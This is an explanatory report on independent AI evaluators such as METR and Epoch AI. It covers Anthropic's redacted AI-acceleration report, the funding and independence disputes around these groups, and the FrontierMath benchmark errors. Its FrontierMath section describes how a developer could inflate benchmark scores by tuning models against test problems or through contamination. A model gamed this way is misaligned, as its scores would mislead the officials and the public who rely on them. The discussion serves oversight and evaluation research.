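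METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. The published confidence interval covers the statistical uncertainty in the index scores but not the evidence about causes or bottlenecks, so the public still has to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right choice. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own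 analysis in the coming weeks.

Both reasons are plausible, but either could lead Anthropic to make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much it removed for safety and how much to protect its business. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Neither reason explains why a government body that can keep information confidential shouldn't see the evidence.

### Two versions of the August risk report

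Anthropic had published an account of its acceleration in August, which METR could compare with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators.

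METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

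"Not yet by a factor of 2" was probably true, but an official who read only that would have missed how close Anthropic thought it was. METR's access therefore let the public learn something that Anthropic's report had left out. METR also criticised the report in public and disclosed the redactions. All of this counts against the conclusion of Le Fil IA's *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (2026), an AI-written news item, that independent audits remain a public relations exercise as long as companies choose what evaluators can show. Le Fil IA's criticism is fairer when applied to the evidence, since Anthropic did decide how much of it anyone else could examine.

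### The letter from the Commons committee

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the Commons, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. He asked for the unredacted report, or some other form of access to the missing material, and for the basis for each redaction. He set a deadline of 4 December, Faisal reports. McCandlish had defended the redactions three weeks earlier, but only in general terms.

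Faisal's article mistakenly reports that METR warned of a further acceleration "by a factor of 1.3 to 3", an error that an official could easily copy. That range is METR's uncertainty about the current rate compared with the earlier one, and METR gave no such figure for a further acceleration.

The committee had been asking about access for some time. In September, it invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a hearing. Its possible questions included whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent safety testing, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). At the hearing on 13 October, Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith described the company's safety processes as "rigorous", LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reports. METR's staff were still working at Anthropic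 then, so the MPs couldn't ask him about their findings.

The committee published its own report on 18 November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the report listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee proposed a regulator that could require such verification and pause risky training. Byrne's letter nine days later illustrates the problem, since he was asking a company for evidence that no British regulator could demand.

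### Other official reactions

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that AI building better models without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He cited AISI's view that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. AISI gave the warning in a letter that the government published the same day. AISI also said that signs of self-improving AI might become available only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The warning is consistent with METR's findings, but it independently confirms the factor of two only if AISI had its own data on Anthropic's progress.

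Burnham wants Britain to make independent verification of how developers manage risks one of the principles of its G20 presidency. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Even if the American body received the unredacted evidence, it would have far fewer resources than AISI to check it.

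### More relevant, harder to check

METR's public time horizons usually describe models that companies have already released. The Anthropic assessment concerns how soon more capable models will arrive, which is more useful to a government deciding how quickly to legislate. If ministers expect a dangerous capability in two years at the old rate, METR's range moves that date to between eight and 18 months from now.

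Outsiders can examine the public series much more closely than the Anthropic assessment. Fithian could recalculate the time horizons with a different statistical model. In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues included a method section, robustness checks and technical appendices. For the Anthropic assessment, dprkay could redraw the chart of index scores, but no outsider could repeat METR's judgement about bottlenecks.

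Companies can publish more than Anthropic did without revealing how they train their models. OpenAI has published how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths, and Naam notes that Anthropic had not released data of comparable detail and quality. Such figures would help outsiders check whether AI assistance is increasing as quickly as METR believes, though they wouldn't replace the missing evidence on algorithms.

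### Who else could see the evidence

The most direct solution is to let a public body see the unredacted report and the data behind it. AISI has the technical staff for this, and it could tell ministers whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without publishing trade secrets. But it currently depends on companies' cooperation. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The government replied that AISI continued to work closely with the company. A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on companies' cooperation.

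Much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about it, so a second evaluator could work from the same data and write down its estimate before seeing METR's. If it also arrived at about two, officials would have more reason to trust the figure, and if it arrived at 1.3, they would know how much depends on judgement. Both groups would still rely on Anthropic for complete data, so the second should also be able to request data that METR never saw.

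Anthropic has already agreed to narrower redactions for other work. An arrangement announced on 15 October, separate from the November assessment, gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Similar terms for studies of AI acceleration would probably leave more evidence in the published version, but the exception for architecture details could still cover some of the algorithmic progress that officials most need to understand.

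## Who funds these organisations, and the disputes over their independence

Officials who can't see the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic have to decide how far to trust METR, so it matters who funds it. METR relies on donations and refuses money from AI companies, while Epoch AI accepts both. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has supported at least three of the five bodies. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a forum post that tracks such giving, puts its AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026.

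### Donations, contracts and free access

Epoch AI publishes the most detail about its funding. *Our funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totalling $47.8 million. The latest, $22.7 million in October 2026, is larger than everything the foundation gave Epoch up to the end of 2025. The other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the donated money on the list.

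Epoch also sells its services. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as governments and investment firms, but it doesn't publish what they paid. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in AI and chip shares, reasoning that these will gain most in a world where its work matters most. Because Epoch publishes projections of chip demand, it would do better to state how much it holds.

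RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and governments and other public bodies sponsor much of its research, according to its *How We're Funded*. Open Philanthropy first gave to RAND in April 2023, with a gift of $5.5 million, according to the *RAND Corporation* page of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists later gifts, as does Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, which copies the donor's records.

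| Date | Gift to RAND | Main uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training, research fund on emerging technology | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
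| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several programmes, including the research fund | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Longterm Wiki |

These gifts total $37 million, but the list is incomplete. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles tax filings, lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 alone. Even if all of that had arrived in 2024, it would have been less than 8% of RAND's revenue that year, which doc.surf's *RAND Corporation* puts at $514 million. Good Ventures presumably funds a much larger share of RAND's AI research. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend all the gifts in the table except the last.

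CSET depended far more heavily on the same donor. The Washington Examiner reports that it received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost its entire funding at the time. That is about twice what Epoch has received from the foundation since 2022.

METR names many donors but gives no amounts, so outsiders know less about the size of its donations than about Epoch's. The named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and AISI. The list doesn't mention Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". A small part of METR's income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. METR's confidentiality policy covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

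METR's rules on company money are stricter. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's founder wrote that it was previously open to gifts from such employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). She gave this and the free use of companies' models as examples of METR's "conflicting incentives". METR still accepts free access and what it calls "significant free tokens", the credits that pay for running a model.

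The AI Index relies on philanthropy and corporate sponsors, but Stanford HAI doesn't state how much each contributes. A third-party wiki from Business Data Solutions lists Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, Infosys and Quid as supporters of the 2026 edition. If the list is right, two developers help fund a report that covers their own models, and Quid both sponsors the Index and supplies its investment figures. The steering committee includes people with posts at Salesforce and AI21 Labs. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI presents the Index as a neutral alternative to data from "organizations with a stake in the technology's success", although some of its own sponsors have such a stake.

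### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch's worst dispute was over FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. Models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%, and Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Until then, the public didn't know that OpenAI was involved.

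Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about OpenAI's funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* put the number of mathematicians at more than 60. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that most people had assumed only Epoch could see the problems.

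Epoch then disclosed the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could read all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model on the benchmark but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else (Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*).

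Epoch AI gave two somewhat different accounts of why it hadn't disclosed OpenAI's involvement. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, first replied on LessWrong that the contract had "specifically prevented" it from disclosing who was paying and what data OpenAI could see. In a later statement, Epoch wrote that it had needed permission to name OpenAI in public, but could have told all the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and had told only some of them. The contract therefore explains why the public didn't know about OpenAI, but not why many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was involved.

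Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Commenters replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running each experimental version of a model on the problems and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's result was legitimate and that the company had no incentive to lie about its internal test results. But he added that Epoch had not yet verified the result and that the set of 50 problems was still in development.

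Those 50 problems could provide only a rough check. If a model truly solves a quarter of such problems, the standard error of its score on 50 of them is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.06$$

Its score would usually fall between 13% and 37%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a model that scores 25% from one that scores 2%, but too wide to show whether access to the other problems had raised OpenAI's score by five points.

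OpenAI's funding was probably modest. One commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems rather than 300. The top of that range is about 4% of what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch. Epoch had a decent reason to take the money, because the benchmark was expensive to build and Epoch had approached several other funders first. Some critics objected only to the secrecy, not to the funding or even OpenAI's access.

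Epoch apologised and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It still works for OpenAI, and its funding page lists two FrontierMath projects for the company in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. Officials can now quickly look up this relationship, which they couldn't do when OpenAI announced the o3 score.

### RAND and the executive order

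In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy and its part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the charges in a letter to Matheny in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)). He wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help. He also cited Politico's finding that RAND had provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report to the government. A RAND spokesperson replied that it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions.

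Cruz's best evidence is a comparison of Senate testimony with Biden's executive order. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, gave a subcommittee six policy recommendations on 19 September 2023. By Cruz's count, all six were in the order, which Biden signed six weeks later. The overlap makes it likely that RAND influenced the order, though other people were proposing similar rules. It doesn't show that RAND's donor was behind the recommendations.

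In his letter, Cruz correctly put Open Philanthropy's gifts at $16 million for 2023, but he called it the "charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny was one of five trustees overseeing Anthropic, citing an announcement from a year earlier. The letter is openly partisan and presents the order as a plan to restrict speech, so it is a poor guide to Section 4's purpose.

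The timing of the gifts looks worse than it is. Alstott had already made his recommendations in public when Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order. The April gift came early enough to have had an influence, and it partly paid for research meant to inform policymakers. Nothing in the letter shows that either gift paid for the drafting, or that RAND's staff would have given different advice without it. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, but as the Washington Examiner points out about CSET, this can still give a wealthy donor's preferences more weight in policy.

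RAND says in its FAQ, "We do not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes." But its six recommendations to Congress and draft text for an executive order are advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word. Governments regularly ask outside experts for draft language, and providing it is not improper. Still, RAND would be more convincing if it admitted that this is advocacy and explained how it keeps such work separate from its research.

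### The House Science Committee's letter

The same month, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the US standards agency, which was setting up an AI safety institute that would fund outside research. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They also pointed to disagreement over the field's scope and definitions. They asked NIST to award the money transparently and brief them on how it would do so (Office of Rep. Foushee (2023)). The passages Foushee's office quoted name no organisation.

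NIST replied only that it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED article copied by AIPressRoom. On 19 December, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on how to evaluate AI models, though WIRED couldn't tell whether the letter had prompted this. The research group Data & Society cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024). Its paraphrase, that AI safety methods "lack scientific validity", is harsher than the sentences the congresswoman's office published.

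The charge of self-reference fits these organisations fairly well, and their funding pages make it easier to document than it was in 2023. METR and the AI Index have both paid Epoch for work. AISI funds METR and has compared its own doubling time with one calculated from METR's data. Jean-Stanislas Denain, whom the 2026 AI Index thanks for supplying Epoch's data, is now on METR's staff list. These ties make agreement between the organisations weaker confirmation of a figure, though they don't make the figure wrong.

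### Four kinds of conflict

The disputes mix up several concerns that affect the five organisations differently.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Donors with a view on AI risk | Need for companies' access | Policy advice alongside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free tokens | Several | High | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Commissioned work | Nearly all listed donations | Some | Seldom |
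| RAND | Not among its main sources | A small share of total revenue | Some, for testing models | Yes |
| CSET | Little sign of any | Nearly all funding in 2019–2021 | Low | Yes |
| AI Index | Reported sponsors include Google and OpenAI | Open Philanthropy a reported sponsor | Some, for benchmark scores | Seldom |

Company funding is most worrying when the funder's own products are being evaluated. FrontierMath is the clearest case, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned it and had its models tested on it. Epoch's estimates of training compute are less of a concern, since developers don't commission their own entries in the database.

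Donors who worry about AI risk may want governments to take it seriously, even though they have no product to sell. Moskovitz also had a financial interest, as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer removes his personal gain, but if the charity keeps the shares, its grant budget will depend partly on how well Anthropic does.

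METR's main weakness is its dependence on companies for access. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR could use donations to pay for public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones. In an older statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early evaluations for companies as informal and said it wanted formal commitments on access. Such commitments protect an evaluator better than a ban on payment does, because a company can punish criticism by withdrawing informal access. CSET is the least exposed to this risk, since it collects procurement notices that the Chinese military publishes.

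When the same adviser supplies both the data and the recommendation, officials have nobody to question whether one follows from the other. METR has advised the White House to lead work on measuring the kind of autonomy that METR itself measures. While Matheny was at the White House, he hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan became a leading architect of the chip controls. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university, so Open Philanthropy wasn't indirectly funding a White House official. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

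Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by refusing to make policy recommendations. It says it might point out that a compute threshold has to rise if a law is to cover only a limited number of developers, but it wouldn't advise raising it. Yet its founder, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the EU study that recommended a higher threshold. The rule may apply only to Epoch as an organisation, not to its staff, but a civil servant reading the study is unlikely to notice the difference.

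### What the results say about bias

RAND and METR have both published unwelcome findings, which is hard to reconcile with simple capture, in which the funder or host gets the conclusion it wants. RAND had accepted $16 million from a foundation concerned about AI risk when it reported that chatbots had not measurably improved plans for a biological attack. METR depended on Anthropic for access, but wrote that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating.

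Each result tests only one kind of influence, though. RAND's finding is evidence against control by a donor worried about AI, but it suited AI companies. METR's criticism is evidence against control by Anthropic, though donors who fear AI risk had no reason to object to it. To rule out both kinds of influence at one organisation, an official would want to see it publish some findings that disappointed its donors and others that disappointed the companies it works with. Two examples are also a small sample, and outsiders can't see unpublished studies.

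Bias can also enter earlier, in the choice of what to study. RAND's topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", according to its FAQ. Epoch describes its view of which questions matter as "opinionated", and METR's mission is to find evidence of AI capabilities and risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. Even an honest study of biological attacks directs attention to that risk. RAND's null result shows that its researchers were willing to report an answer their donor may not have expected, but it does not show that a neutral body would have chosen the same question.

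Officials can get several estimates of how quickly AI agents are improving at software and cyberattacks, largely because funders and researchers who worry about losing control of AI wanted them. A ministry more concerned with errors in welfare decisions or the quality of AI tutoring will find less in the work of METR and Epoch, but the lack of figures doesn't mean those problems are small. Governments can fill some of these gaps by commissioning studies of their own choosing, as the European Commission did, provided they don't ask the same people to supply both the data and the recommendation.

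## Whether open methods and updated data can replace peer review

Most of the figures officials take from METR and Epoch AI were not peer reviewed first. Instead, both organisations publish data and code, and correct their figures when they find mistakes. Each made a large correction in 2026, METR to its time horizons and Epoch to its FrontierMath benchmark. These corrections are the best evidence of how well this approach works.

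### Why officials use these figures

Officials clearly use this data. The Council of Economic Advisers took data from Epoch for eight of its 14 charts, and the European AI Office pays both Epoch and METR. There is much less evidence of why they chose these sources, because neither a citation nor a contract records the reason. The most likely explanation is that they had no alternative, since no statistical office publishes comparable figures, but this is an inference.

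How quickly METR publishes its figures is better documented. According to the log on its tracker, METR added OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day each model came out. Claude Opus 4.5 took 25 days and Gemini 3 Pro took 11 weeks. METR's original paper appeared at a conference nearly nine months after it was posted online, so an official who waited for refereed numbers would have had them for only one of these four models, o3.

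METR also deliberately chose a unit that people understand. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that they "needed an interpretable metric", although time horizons use data inefficiently. In its January note, METR says it did not fit a more flexible curve partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's founder Beth Barnes, describes the trend as AI managing an hour-long task half the time, up from 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that. A minister can follow this without knowing what a logistic curve is. But a familiar unit can't be the whole explanation, because the EU wrote a threshold of 10^25 FLOP into law even though hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of what a FLOP is.

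Some testimony about the METR chart's influence comes from the AI world, but none comes from ministries. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. The show notes to Latent Space's *METR’s Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals, Threat Models* include a complaint that the chart made millions of impressions on people who don't understand or care about the error bars. METR's 17 updates between March 2025 and May 2026 presumably added to its influence, since each gave newsletters a reason to show the chart again. A one-off experiment like RAND's has no updates to prompt repeat coverage.

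### What outsiders can check

Referees check a study's methods, ask for tests that the authors left out, and make them drop claims that the evidence doesn't support. The journal's acceptance then certifies the work for readers who can't judge it themselves. Open data can do some of this only if outsiders can see enough to check the work, and the five organisations differ a lot in what they show. The RAND row covers only its biological experiment.

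| Organisation | Data | Code or method | Tasks or raw sources | Record of changes | Outside reanalysis | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Test results, average human times | Code public | About 15% of tasks public | Dated log | Several | NeurIPS, first paper |
| Epoch AI | Model database public | Code for running FrontierMath public | 12 of 338 FrontierMath problems public | Dated logs | Little that is independent | ICML, paper on the supply of text |
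| RAND | Each team's score | Described in the report | Names of the AI models withheld | Interim and final reports | Criticism, no repeat of the test | One of three reviewers from outside RAND |
| CSET | Supply-chain dataset public | Search steps described | Notices the Chinese military had published | Updates announced, old data not kept online | Similar findings from WireScreen's records | CSET publishes its own reports |
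| AI Index | Raw data with each edition | Described in an appendix | Mostly other bodies' data | Yearly editions | Little | Contributors named, reviewers not identified |

METR is the most open of the five and the one that outsiders have reanalysed most. Openness is probably not the only reason, because METR's chart is famous and a critic who finds a flaw in it can expect readers. CSET's supply-chain data are also public but have received far less scrutiny.

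### An outside reanalysis and METR's reply

Public data allow outsiders to reanalyze results. For example, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, fits a new statistical model to METR's published passes and failures. METR's own model treats all tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard, while the new one lets their difficulty vary. The differences turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

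The author then tried four growth paths, including one that levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If that is right, an official can't tell from METR's data alone whether the trend will continue, speed up or stop.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the author hadn't used METR's older results, which go back to 2019, and doubted that the other curves would fit them. The author added those results and refitted all four curves, which still fit nearly equally well. METR's staff also disputed the post's description of how METR calculates its 80% horizon, and the author conceded the point in the comments. This exchange was close to one between authors and referees, except that anyone can read it.

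The exchange had weaknesses that a journal might have caught. The author conceded the mistake about the 80% horizon, but the post still contains it. AI coding tools chose the statistical model's starting assumptions. The author considered them "reasonable enough", but a referee would probably have asked for results under different ones. The public files contain only an average human time for each task, so the author couldn't properly account for variation between people.

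Critics also choose what to examine. In the same discussion, a statistician who works with METR wrote that critics say surprisingly little about tasks whose human completion times are only estimates, calling this "one of the most straightforward limitations". The post's author had mostly used the times as given, and learned from the reply that a field in the data file marks which times are estimates.

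Other reanalyses have supported METR's trend. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, replaced METR's S-shaped curve with one that can take any shape as long as it never rises. The doubling time for models since 2023 changed from 121 days to 130, which suggests that the estimate depends little on the curve's shape.

Gulyas's claim to have found a better curve is harder to accept. It rests on the curve's 8% smaller error in predicting held-back results, but Gulyas doesn't say whether the test kept related tasks together. Any competent referee would have asked, because if it didn't, the curve may have been tested on near-copies of the tasks used to fit it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) avoids this problem by holding back whole families of tasks. The best predictor in METR's test was an S-shaped curve with the same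 slope for every AI model, and METR doesn't list Gulyas's type of curve among the runners-up.

### Tests that nobody can demand

A critic can't make anyone run a missing test, but when the data is public, someone else sometimes runs it. Witkin argued that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, and that including it would make them enormous. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data and found that including it widened the intervals by 14%. This made both the original claim and the criticism more precise.

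But the 14% covers only random variation. Witkin also objected that METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which might have encouraged them to work slowly. Reanalysing the same times can't settle this, because that would require timing a new group of testers.

Witkin also used METR's public files to estimate that almost two thirds of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection, carried some risk of contamination, where a model might have seen the task or its solution in training. METR's recalculation without its public tasks addresses only part of this objection, because METR counted just 28 of 157 HCAST tasks as public. Witkin seems to have reached a much higher share by using a broader definition of what a model might have seen.

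METR ran this check voluntarily. It did not comment on Witkin's article before publication and was not obliged to. In peer review, an author who ignores a referee risks rejection, so a referee can get a good question answered even when no outsider has the data or time to answer it.

### METR's mistake of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which had penalized steep slopes. It changed a single setting from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

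The mistake apparently dated from METR's first paper in March 2025, so it stood for more than 11 months. METR doesn't say in its post who noticed it. Kwa and colleagues had published the code for their figures with the original preprint, and several outsiders had worked with METR's data in the meantime. Public code made it possible to find the mistake, but didn't ensure that anyone would find it quickly.

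Peer review didn't catch the error either, and the paper passed review at NeurIPS with the penalty still in place. The referees had less reason to notice the penalty because it had much less effect on the 50% horizons of the older models. It became important only after the review, when newer models approached the limit of METR's tasks. Errors like this are a strong argument for continuing checks, since a journal normally reviews a paper only once.

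METR handled the correction well in most respects. It recorded the change in its log the same day and listed it in its progress report for February. Seventeen days after the fix, it published a long post about other assumptions that could be wrong, most of which would lower its 50% horizons further if corrected. But officials who look only at the log won't learn which values changed.

### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

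FrontierMath is a harder test of the idea that expert review makes a source reliable because, according to Epoch AI, expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. It also offered a bounty for reporting errors.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

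The second reviewers can't simply have drawn an unusually good sample. Suppose they looked at only 20 problems from a set in which 42% were faulty. If they caught every error, the probability of finding no more than one would be:

$$0.58^{20} + 20 \times 0.42 \times 0.58^{19} \approx 0.0003$$

That is about one chance in 3,500. Either the reviewers missed most of the errors, or Epoch added much worse problems after the review, or both. The first is very plausible, because the problems can take a specialist days to solve.

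Epoch AI had earlier warnings of errors. In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, it reported finding faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and gave the models credit for answers it had wrongly marked as incorrect. It fixed those two problems and updated the scores, but the full correction came later. The reference site systems-analysis.ru dates the completion of the 300 easier problems to February 2025 and of the 50 hardest (Tier 4) to June 2025, so some errors had stood for more than 15 months.

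Epoch found the errors itself, but OpenAI may have paid for the review. Epoch's funding page lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its 2026 projects for OpenAI, and this may be the same review. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to want it, because the errors had been lowering its models' scores. The corrections also raised other companies' scores, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

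Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by an AI consultancy, puts GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% (roughly 17 problems solved) before the correction and 72.5% (roughly 29) after it. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so the correction explains the whole increase only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12. Some of the increase may be variation between runs, but the old score was clearly far too low.

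An official who used FrontierMath to compare models would have reached mostly correct conclusions, but would have been badly wrong to cite it as evidence of how much research mathematics AI could do. Epoch has recalculated scores for only some models, so anyone comparing an old model with a new one also has to check that both scores come from the same version of the benchmark.

### Corrections that don't reach the reader

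No government is known to have amended a document because of either correction. The White House report of January 2026 contains a chart of METR's horizons from before the correction, and its web page has no revision note. This does little harm, because the chart's values were soon out of date anyway. An uncorrected score on a mathematics benchmark is more likely to mislead, because readers expect the result of a finished test to stay the same.

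Secondhand reports of a correction can also be wrong. METR reported that its penalty had made strong models' horizons too long, and that the other reasonable curves it tried lowered them by up to 35%. MindStudio's *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, a software company's blog post, claims instead that the penalty had made recent horizons too short and that a better curve would raise them by 35%. A reader of the post would raise Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 16, while METR's most cautious curve would give about eight.

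Errors can also spread through copied data. Epoch AI republishes METR's values on a page called *METR Time Horizons*, so a mistake by METR can appear there too. One sentence on that page also wrongly describes a time horizon as the longest task a model can complete. If METR corrects its own page, neither the copied values nor that description changes automatically.

Epoch is unusually well placed to tell users about revisions because it already keeps a list of documents that mention its work. It could write to the organisations on that list whenever it changes a figure they used. Officials could make this easier by stating in each report which version of the data they used and whom to contact about corrections.

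### Secret tasks and expensive reruns

Publishing every task would let far more people look for errors, but it would also let AI companies train their models on the answers. To guard against this, when METR tests an open model through an outside computing provider, it uses only providers that keep no data from the runs. Outsiders can recalculate METR's horizons from its passes and failures, but because most tasks remain private, they can't check whether those tasks had clear instructions or fair scoring.

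FrontierMath is hard for outsiders to check because only 12 of its 338 problems are public. OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI was testing, could read most of the others. Withholding some problems from OpenAI allowed one useful check. On Tier 4, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI hadn't seen and only five of the other 28. That is decent evidence that OpenAI hadn't trained the model on the problems it could see, but it doesn't help find wrong answers in the benchmark.

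Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a later benchmark that doesn't depend on secrecy. Nobody had solved any of its 68 mathematical problems by August 2026, so there are no answers to leak. Each problem has been translated into Lean, a formal language for proofs, so a computer can check a proposed proof. The translations could still contain errors, but outsiders can look for them. Few of the questions that officials ask about AI have answers that a computer can verify this way.

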